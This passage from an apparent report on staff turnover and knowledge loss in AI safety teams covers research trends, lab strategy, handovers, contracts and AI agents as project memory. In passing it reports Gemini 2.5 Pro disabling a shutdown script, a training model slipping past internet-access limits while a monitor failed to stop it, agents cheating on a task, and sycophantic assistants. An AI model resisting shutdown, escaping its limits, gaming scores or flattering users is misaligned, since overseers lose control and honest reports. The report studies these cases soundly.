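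Silva collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model sorted them by main focus into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. In a second round, a model kept only papers in which safety mattered at least as much as any other goal, then assigned each a main subject. This left 2,182 safety papers from the six years.

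Multiplying the shares by each year's total gives the approximate number of papers.

| Subject | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Share of all conference papers, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | 0.09% to 0.04% |
| Interpretability, including monitoring | 19 | 417 | 0.27% to 2.1% |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and risk evaluation | 6 | 770 | 0.09% to 3.8% |
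| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 0.5% to 6.4% |

Agent foundations lost almost its entire share of papers, even though the number of papers on it rose slightly. It would have needed about 226 papers in 2025 to keep its 2020 share. Interpretability lost over 20 percentage points while its output grew more than twentyfold. Most of the change came from research on chatbots, which barely existed as a subject in 2020. This research covered attacking chatbots, defending them and training them to behave better.

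The 2020 figures also depend on a few papers. If two of the six agent foundations papers had been classified under another subject, the share would have been 12% instead of 17.6%, and Silva marks any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. Two language models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough to a paper, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. The count leaves out journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, so it misses Anthropic's interpretability archive and research agendas like Alex Altair's.

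The figures also don't separate reverse-engineering from more practical uses of interpretability, so the interpretability share might hardly have moved even if every team in the field had made the same change as DeepMind's. Finding out whether researchers abandon long projects would require following the same people from year to year.

### DeepMind's turn to Gemini

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind. In October 2024 it moved the team that builds the Gemini app into the merged lab. DeepMind, which had spent years on long scientific projects such as AlphaFold, now also had to build Google's main AI product and compete with OpenAI.

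Product demands probably explain part of what happened to the AlphaFold2 team, since DeepMind reassigned some authors to projects related to Gemini. But other authors moved to scientific projects that have little to do with chatbots. Weak results can't be the reason, given AlphaFold's success.

The evidence that Gemini changed the interpretability team's course is weaker. Google DeepMind denies that the team had to prove itself useful to Google and says the team has a lot of autonomy. Employees might say so in public whether or not it was true. More persuasively, the team recommends the same approach to academics, who have no Google product to support, and credits researchers outside the large labs with arguing for it first.

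The team does work on Gemini, and its researchers read records of Gemini 3 Pro's training to look for strange behaviour and for signs that the model knew it was being tested. They found some of both, including a remark by the model that its "trust in reality is fading". Google's safety report on the model briefly discussed the work. A product manager might have asked for this study, but a safety researcher could easily have chosen it too, because few people outside the company can see such records.

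Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that pressure to release products quickly, competition between countries and the ease of simple tests all draw effort away from studying how models work inside. They do not claim to have proved that these pressures caused the labs to change. They name Anthropic as the exception among the largest labs. By Lindsey's account, Anthropic's team was already changing its priorities by then, although its new work still relies heavily on looking inside models.

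### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Short stays | Plans shorten most where people leave fastest, or after departures rise | Two teams shortened their plans at labs with high retention |
| Expected rapid progress | Different labs begin to favour early results at around the same time, even if long projects are going well | The two teams announced similar changes a year apart |
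| Weak results | Teams drop methods that fail practical tests and keep those that pass | DeepMind's team cut back on sparse autoencoders but kept them for discovery; Anthropic's still develops them |
| Commercial focus | Managers move people to products, even from successful projects | DeepMind moved some AlphaFold2 authors to Gemini; neither interpretability team reports such an order |

The DeepMind team is the clearest case of weak results leading to cutbacks. It named the tests that autoencoders had failed and reduced its work on them. Weak results explain the change at Anthropic less well, since its team still finds autoencoders valuable and attributes the change to the need for safety work now.

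Short stays are a weaker explanation, though they may have played some part at DeepMind. Its ratio of hires to departures fell sharply between 2023 and 2026, so its researchers may have come to expect more departures. Anthropic's ratio was far higher, yet its team made a similar change. Something that affected both labs, such as the rapid improvement of AI models, is therefore a more likely cause than turnover at either.

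A simple calculation shows how urgency can also outweigh turnover. Suppose AI advanced enough to make a project's results too late to be useful arrives at a constant rate of 0.25 a year. This invented rate gives even odds that it arrives within about three years, and a four-year project a 37% chance of finishing in time. At Anthropic's departure rate, a researcher has a 64% chance of staying for those four years. Colleagues may also be able to finish the work of someone who leaves, but they can't make a late result useful.

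But urgency doesn't always favour short projects. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding how AI systems work inside before they become overwhelmingly powerful. That is a reason to speed up a long project, and it becomes a reason to drop the project only once people doubt it can finish in time. DeepMind's disappointing results and short deadlines therefore probably reinforced each other, since with 20 years to spare the team might have waited for better autoencoders.

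Commercial and safety motives are hard to separate in Anthropic's case. The company needs to explain publicly why its models attacked real systems, and customers presumably want assurance that it won't happen again. Safety researchers would want the attacks investigated even if Anthropic sold nothing. The team's response to a problem that could delay a profitable release would be a clearer test, because the two motives would then conflict.

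All of this evidence comes from established teams that changed direction, so we can learn much less from it about projects that never started because someone like Mei expected to leave. Short stays could be affecting which projects researchers start at both labs, even if they had nothing to do with either announcement.

### When stopping is good judgement

A team may be right to drop a failing line of research. Google DeepMind argues that sticking with a great idea is easier than working out which ideas are great. Researchers who have spent years on a method may also be slow to notice that a simpler one works better.

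In an example from the DeepMind team, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like resistance to human control. Before using complicated tools, the researchers read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told the model that shutting down came first, it always complied. Months of work on the model's internal activity might have given the same answer or a worse one.

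The team's two-week limit follows from this reasoning. Suppose one research idea in ten is good, and every good idea shows promise within two weeks. A team that gives each idea two weeks will find a good one after 20 weeks on average, while a team that gives each idea a year will need ten years. If only half of the good ideas show promise that quickly, the first team will need 40 weeks on average and will discard one good idea for each one it finds. That is still much faster, but it could be the wrong choice if the most important ideas are the ones that need longer.

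The first commenter below the team's post objected similarly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the greatest discoveries and wants some of the field to continue with it, though its own members disagree about how much of it to do. The team also allows a researcher to try one approach after another to the same hard problem, and to take longer over work that produces results slowly, such as designing new kinds of model.

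When one team stops, others can carry on. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on the subject. Goodfire is among the groups that remain optimistic. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that a language model's own neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. The paper accompanies an essay by Cammarata that disputes superposition, the idea that led researchers to sparse autoencoders.

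If the essay is right, the failure of autoencoders was a good reason to drop them but not to give up on reverse-engineering. DeepMind's team may still have made a sensible decision given the evidence it had in 2025. Its researchers published their reasons in detail, and those still at the lab can reconsider them as new results come in.

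## Keeping knowledge and people: records, handovers, contracts and AI agents

Few teams record a dead end as thoroughly as DeepMind's interpretability team did with sparse autoencoders. To protect a long project, a lab can keep better records, share responsibility among several people, pay them to stay, restrict where they can work next, or use AI agents to search old work and speed up new work. Nobody seems to have published a trial of any of these measures on an AI safety team, so most of the evidence comes from other workplaces.

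### Small findings, failures and shared code

Researchers usually write papers about positive, finished results, and much of what Mei needed from Sofia was neither. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes some material of this kind in *Circuits Updates*, whose informal entries presumably take far less time to write than a paper.

The October 2026 issue describes an improvement to the Jacobian lens, the team's tool for reading concepts from a model's middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each number in one layer affects each number in a later one, and the tool averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain that some positions give very noisy tables, which spoil the average. Their version sorts a layer's activity into clusters, fits a table to each, and learns how much weight to give each one, which in practice mostly means discarding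 the bad clusters. A researcher could easily learn to ignore noisy readings without telling anyone, just as Sofia learned to shorten her inputs.

Ayonrinde led this project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, where researchers typically stay only a few months. The code, the finished lenses and an online demonstration are public, so a successor can use the method without contacting Ayonrinde.

Biology offers some evidence that sharing materials helps later research. Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern, in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (2011), studied cells and other living materials that moved from individual laboratories to a public collection. Some moved because of a funding decision or a scientist's change of job, which had little to do with how useful the materials were. Other scientists then cited the papers associated with those materials considerably more often than comparable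 papers.

Published failures are rarer. Outsiders cared about DeepMind's disappointing results with autoencoders because many of them were using the method too. Hardly anyone outside Sofia's team would read about her twelve failed detectors, so an internal log would be a better place to record them. If each entry had named the version of the data used, a single note about the bug would have corrected every affected entry.

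Labs also publish safety reports with new models, covering what they tested and found. These reports would be more useful to a successor if they listed what the testers had left out. One line about the 60 discarded questions would have stopped Mei from putting them back.

People also have to be able to find the records. The engineer Calvin French-Owen spent just over a year at OpenAI, during which it grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. According to *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), that put French-Owen in the top 30% of staff by length of service. Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Engineer Details Chaotic Slack-Driven Culture, Prompting Fresh Scrutiny* reports that staff coordinated almost entirely through Slack, and that overlapping projects produced duplicate code libraries. A Slack archive may contain the answer to Mei's question, but she would need to know roughly where and when Sofia had mentioned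 it.

If five people each spend an hour a week keeping records, that adds up to about a month and a half of work a year, which is more than the month Mei lost by repeating unlogged failures. To be worth that time, records also have to prevent some more serious mistakes, such as a test that makes a model look more honest than it is. Most of the benefit goes to a successor rather than the person who writes the records, so managers probably have to ask for records and reward people who keep good ones.

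### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

DeepMind has made it harder to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the lab had introduced stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked some papers, including those with sensitive information about Gemini or comparisons that made it look bad.

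According to joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind defends its publication rules by saying that researchers now learn early which work they can publish and waste less effort on the rest. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The rules also allow some unflattering results, since the interpretability team published its autoencoder failures and later described how Gemini 2.5 Pro had disabled a shutdown script.

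Few authors are likely to leave during a six-month publication embargo. At DeepMind's measured departure rate, a particular author has about a 6% chance of leaving in that time, and the chance that at least one of three leaves is about 17%. Blocking a paper does more damage than delaying it, because outsiders may never learn of the finding and its authors have no publication from the work to show a new employer.

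A lab that keeps research secret can still preserve it for its own staff, however. DeepMind could circulate a blocked paper internally, along with the failed experiments behind it, and staff could still use both after the authors had left. But outsiders couldn't correct the work. Other groups could also lose out: if DeepMind had kept its doubts about autoencoders to itself, they might have spent longer on a method that DeepMind already knew was disappointing.

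### Handovers and shared responsibility

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned in autumn 2026. Robinson had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier models, according to ifeng's *A resignation letter from an OpenAI veteran* (2026). In an Atlantic essay that October, Robinson claimed to be "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" after three and a half years, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) reports. The claim is plausible, since at the growth and departure rates estimated earlier, only about 5% of OpenAI's staff would have been there that long.

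The essay's main complaint was that OpenAI works by trial and error, which guarantees failures that grow more serious as models improve. In one incident, a monitoring system alerted staff that a model in training had got around limits on its internet access, but did not automatically shut the model down as it should have. Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

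Robinson used "redundancy" to mean extra layers of protection that keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Having a second person who understands each safety test would apply the same idea to staffing. Robinson never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control, and argued in the essay that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do".

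*Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2006) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public utility that runs nuclear plants, decides whose knowledge it most urgently needs to preserve. Managers score each employee from 1 to 5 for how soon they are likely to retire and from 1 to 5 for how critical and rare their knowledge is, then multiply the two scores. A result of 20 or more calls for immediate action. The manager then works out what the plant would lose and how to prevent it, perhaps by recording the knowledge, training somebody else, or redesigning the job so that nobody needs it.

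An AI lab can't easily use the first score, because a researcher might resign with only a few weeks' notice. It would do better to assume that anyone might leave and rank people by the second score alone. Imran's knowledge of the software and Sofia's knowledge of the failed experiments might each get a 5, while Mei, a newcomer, might get a 1. The agency's endorsement doesn't show how many problems the method has prevented.

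Hospitals have measured the effect of better handovers. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues studied nine hospitals that taught junior doctors to hand over patients in a standard order, ending with the incoming doctor repeating the main points. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%, and the spoken handovers took no longer. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. A patient's case is much simpler to explain than three years of research, but repeating the main points could help a research team too. If Sofia had asked Mei to explain why the test had 400 questions, both would have learned that Mei didn't know.

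The best protection is for two people to share a responsibility long before either leaves. At OpenAI's departure rate, knowledge that only one person holds has a 55% chance of being lost within four years. If two people hold it, and whenever one leaves the other spends six months training a replacement, the knowledge is lost only if the remaining person also leaves before the training ends. The chance of that within four years is about 12%.

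Sharing responsibility takes time from other work. If Karl spent one day a week on Sofia's experiments, the team would lose a fifth of his theory work. Sharing also fails if both people leave together for the same start-up, and it would not have saved Superalignment, which lost its whole team at once.

### Asking former colleagues and outsiders

If nobody on the team knows the answer, Mei may have to ask Sofia, who now works for a competitor. The secret belongs to Mei's lab, so the lab can let Sofia discuss it with Mei. Sofia's new employer may still object, because a conversation about old methods can easily turn to current ones. A lab could prevent some of these problems by offering departing staff a small fee to answer questions about their old project for a year, and by asking the new employer to agree to the topics.

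Consulting outside safety groups can be risky for researchers. In a case that became public in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an investigation concluded that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The company denies that safety concerns or speaking out were the reason, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the three deny mishandling information and warn that the firings have made colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak attributes his dismissal to his communication with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. Any lab that wants its researchers to consult outsiders needs clear rules on what they can share and someone who can approve requests quickly.

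DeepMind staff are challenging contract clauses that ban them for life from criticising the company, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Google says it doesn't apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want it to change the old ones too. InternetUA's *Google employees forbidden to talk about AI* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report, says dozens of staff discussed the clause in a special group, and that it is unclear whether Google could enforce it. Google presumably meant the clause to cover public criticism, but a former employee might wonder whether it also covers telling a successor that a test was badly designed.

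### Shares and bonuses

Young companies often pay staff partly in shares, handed over in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the remaining shares. Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner measured how much this discourages people from leaving in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (2018). An accounting change had led more than 700 American companies to let executives keep their stock options without waiting. The voluntary departure rate of chief executives at these companies then rose from 6% to 19%.

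If those were yearly rates and continued for four years, 78% of the executives with a waiting period would remain, compared with 43% of those without one. The real long-term difference is probably smaller, because some executives who left immediately had only been waiting for their options. Researchers with offers from several rivals may also be harder to keep, since a new employer can compensate them for the shares they give up.

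Competition is already making labs less willing to delay employees' shares. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had stopped making new employees wait six months for their first shares. The company reportedly wanted newcomers to take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received any shares. The old rule may therefore have encouraged people to stay while discouraging them from starting ambitious work in their first months.

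Retention bonuses work in a similar way. In August 2025, OpenAI promised about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses payable over two years, according to The Verge. Evidence on such payments is limited. *Effective Teacher Retention Bonuses* (Springer, Swain and Rodriguez, 2016) studied a $5,000 bonus for highly rated teachers who stayed in struggling Tennessee schools, and found an appreciable effect only among those who taught subjects with state tests. Bonuses also give people no reason to stay after the last payment, and if everyone's last payment falls in the same month, a team could lose several members at once.

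Shares and bonuses don't stop a lab from reassigning people, as OpenAI did with its heads of Preparedness. A lab could protect a project by paying part of the bonus when the team reaches a milestone, or when a successor can run the experiments without help. Managers would also have to promise not to move people before then, and that promise would need exact terms, as Superalignment's computing allocation shows.

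Delayed pay can also silence people. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. A researcher with smaller savings or less conviction might have stayed quiet. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

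### Non-compete agreements

DeepMind's non-compete clauses make people who leave wait up to a year, with pay, before joining a competitor. British courts can enforce such clauses if they are reasonable. California courts generally won't, so OpenAI and Anthropic can't rely on them for most of their researchers.

In 1985 Michigan repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, while reforming its competition law. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming compared inventors there with inventors in states whose rules had not changed. They found that Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers. The effect was strongest for people with narrow specialities or skills specific to their company, which describes many safety researchers.

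An 8% fall in departures would help a long project only slightly. At a lab with DeepMind's departure rate, it would raise the share of a team remaining after four years from 61% to 63%. Evidence from Hawaii suggests an effect of similar size. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) found that the state's 2015 ban on non-competes for technology workers increased job moves by 11% and new hires' pay by 4%.

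People who leave despite a non-compete may lose some of their expertise. Marx surveyed 1,029 engineers for *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011) and found that those with non-competes were more likely to leave their technical field when they changed jobs, to avoid a possible lawsuit. If Ruth had to wait out a one-year non-compete before starting at her new company, she would need 6.3 years instead of 3.3 to make up for the move, and many researchers would have moved again by then.

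The effect of non-competes on innovation depends on whether one looks at a single company or at all companies. Raffaele Conti's *Do Non-Competition Agreements Lead Firms to Pursue Risky R&D Projects?* (2014) found that companies took on riskier research when states enforced non-competes more strictly, presumably because rivals could not so easily gain their knowledge by hiring their staff. This favours non-competes for a lab planning a long project. But protecting one company's knowledge also keeps others from building on it, and *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) found that a typical tightening of state rules reduced patenting by 16% to 19% over the following ten years.

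Patents are a poor measure of safety research, and a lab might reasonably accept slower innovation elsewhere to finish important safety work. But non-competes particularly harm people who leave because a lab is neglecting safety. They may want to join a more careful lab immediately, as Leike did, but would instead be idle for up to a year. Accepting the lab's money during that year could also make them reluctant to criticise it. Those who stay lose some influence too, because managers have less reason to worry that they will leave. A lab could avoid some of this harm by letting people join universities, non-profits and public institutes immediately, which would keep their expertise in use without giving it to a competitor.

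### Long-term posts outside the companies

A university, non-profit or public institute can more easily offer a researcher a long-term position than high pay. Evidence on academic tenure and long grants suggests that security changes what researchers work on, at least when both their jobs and their funding are secure. These employers also have less reason to keep results secret, which presumably helps Geoffrey Irving, now at AISI, keep publishing with former DeepMind colleagues.

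The drawbacks are lower pay and less access to frontier models and computing power. Such posts suit agent foundations and debate theory better than Ruth's project, which depends on studying the internal activity of a model her employer may not release. A researcher with a secure university job could still lose the project if a company withdrew access to its model.

Institutions do not always last either. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where researchers had worked on long-term risks since 2005, closed in April 2024 after years of difficulty with the university's administration. The same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, stopped supporting its agent foundations team after more than a decade of research in the field, because it no longer expected the work to succeed in time. Both gave researchers far longer than Superalignment had, but a permanent post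 protects a project only while the institution is willing and able to support it.

### AI agents as memory and labour

An AI agent can keep working on a project after the people on it leave. *The second half of harness design* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents such as Claude Code begin each session by loading notes they wrote in earlier ones. Some long-running systems also leave a progress file for the next session. Newer products keep a memory across many tasks, and Zeng and colleagues expect them to become lasting members of research groups.

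The simplest use for Mei would be to have an agent find the day the test shrank from 460 questions to 400, then search that week's messages and code changes for the reason. Agents can also rerun old work. If somebody fixed the bug in Sofia's data, an agent could rerun all eight logged detectors over a weekend, and Mei would recover the two ideas she had wrongly dropped.

Shortening a project also reduces the number of people who leave before it ends. In 2026, agents from the start-up Resolution wrote their 600,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics in about a week. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a similar project on the odd order theorem, a famous result in algebra, which took six years and about 150,000 lines. The two theorems are different and lines of code are a crude measure, but the difference in speed is still very large. At OpenAI's departure rate, three named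 people would have about a 3% chance of all staying for six years, but they would almost certainly all stay for a week.

Resolution's detailed plan also gave any successor an unusually complete account of the project's aims. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it. Few safety projects have both advantages; no program can check, for example, whether Sofia was right to delete 60 questions.

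Agents can't find judgement that nobody recorded, such as an explanation of the deletion that Sofia gave Karl at the whiteboard. The team could record its meetings, but people might then stop voicing half-formed doubts, which are often what a successor most needs to hear. The lab should probably have an agent question Sofia about gaps in her logs before she leaves.

Agents can also make mistakes when they report what is in the records. Zeng and colleagues cite an evaluation of Kosmos, a research system that works for up to 12 hours on an open-ended goal, in which independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. At that rate, a history of Sofia's project with 20 statements would contain about four errors, and Mei might not know enough to spot them. Kosmos's accuracy was lowest, at about 58%, for statements that combined evidence into an interpretation, which are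 the kind a successor needs most. Kosmos dates from 2025, and newer systems may well do better.

Mei could also mislead the agent. A study that Zeng and colleagues cite found that five AI assistants tended to match their users' views. If Mei asks whether Sofia removed the 60 questions because they were duplicates, the agent may agree even if they weren't. She should instead ask why Sofia removed them and insist on seeing the original message or code change.

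A lab could test whether an agent's memory is useful by giving the agent the same decisions to make with the old records, without them, and with another project's records instead. Zeng and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for judging whether an AI system learns from experience. If the agent restores the 60 questions in all three cases, it may be storing the project's history without using it.

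A lab that relies on one AI system for its memory also becomes dependent on the supplier, which may withdraw the model, change its price or alter its behaviour. Notes that one model wrote for itself may be less useful to the next. Checking the system's work with a second company's model helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. In an evaluation of more than 350 language models, pairs of models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. If each question had four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

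Safety teams also need to be careful because the agent keeping their records may be a version of the model they are studying. Some of Anthropic's agents cheated on the weak-to-strong problem, and an agent could similarly distort a project's history if that improved its score. The team should give agents read-only access to the original logs, and someone other than Mei should occasionally check an agent's account of the project against them.
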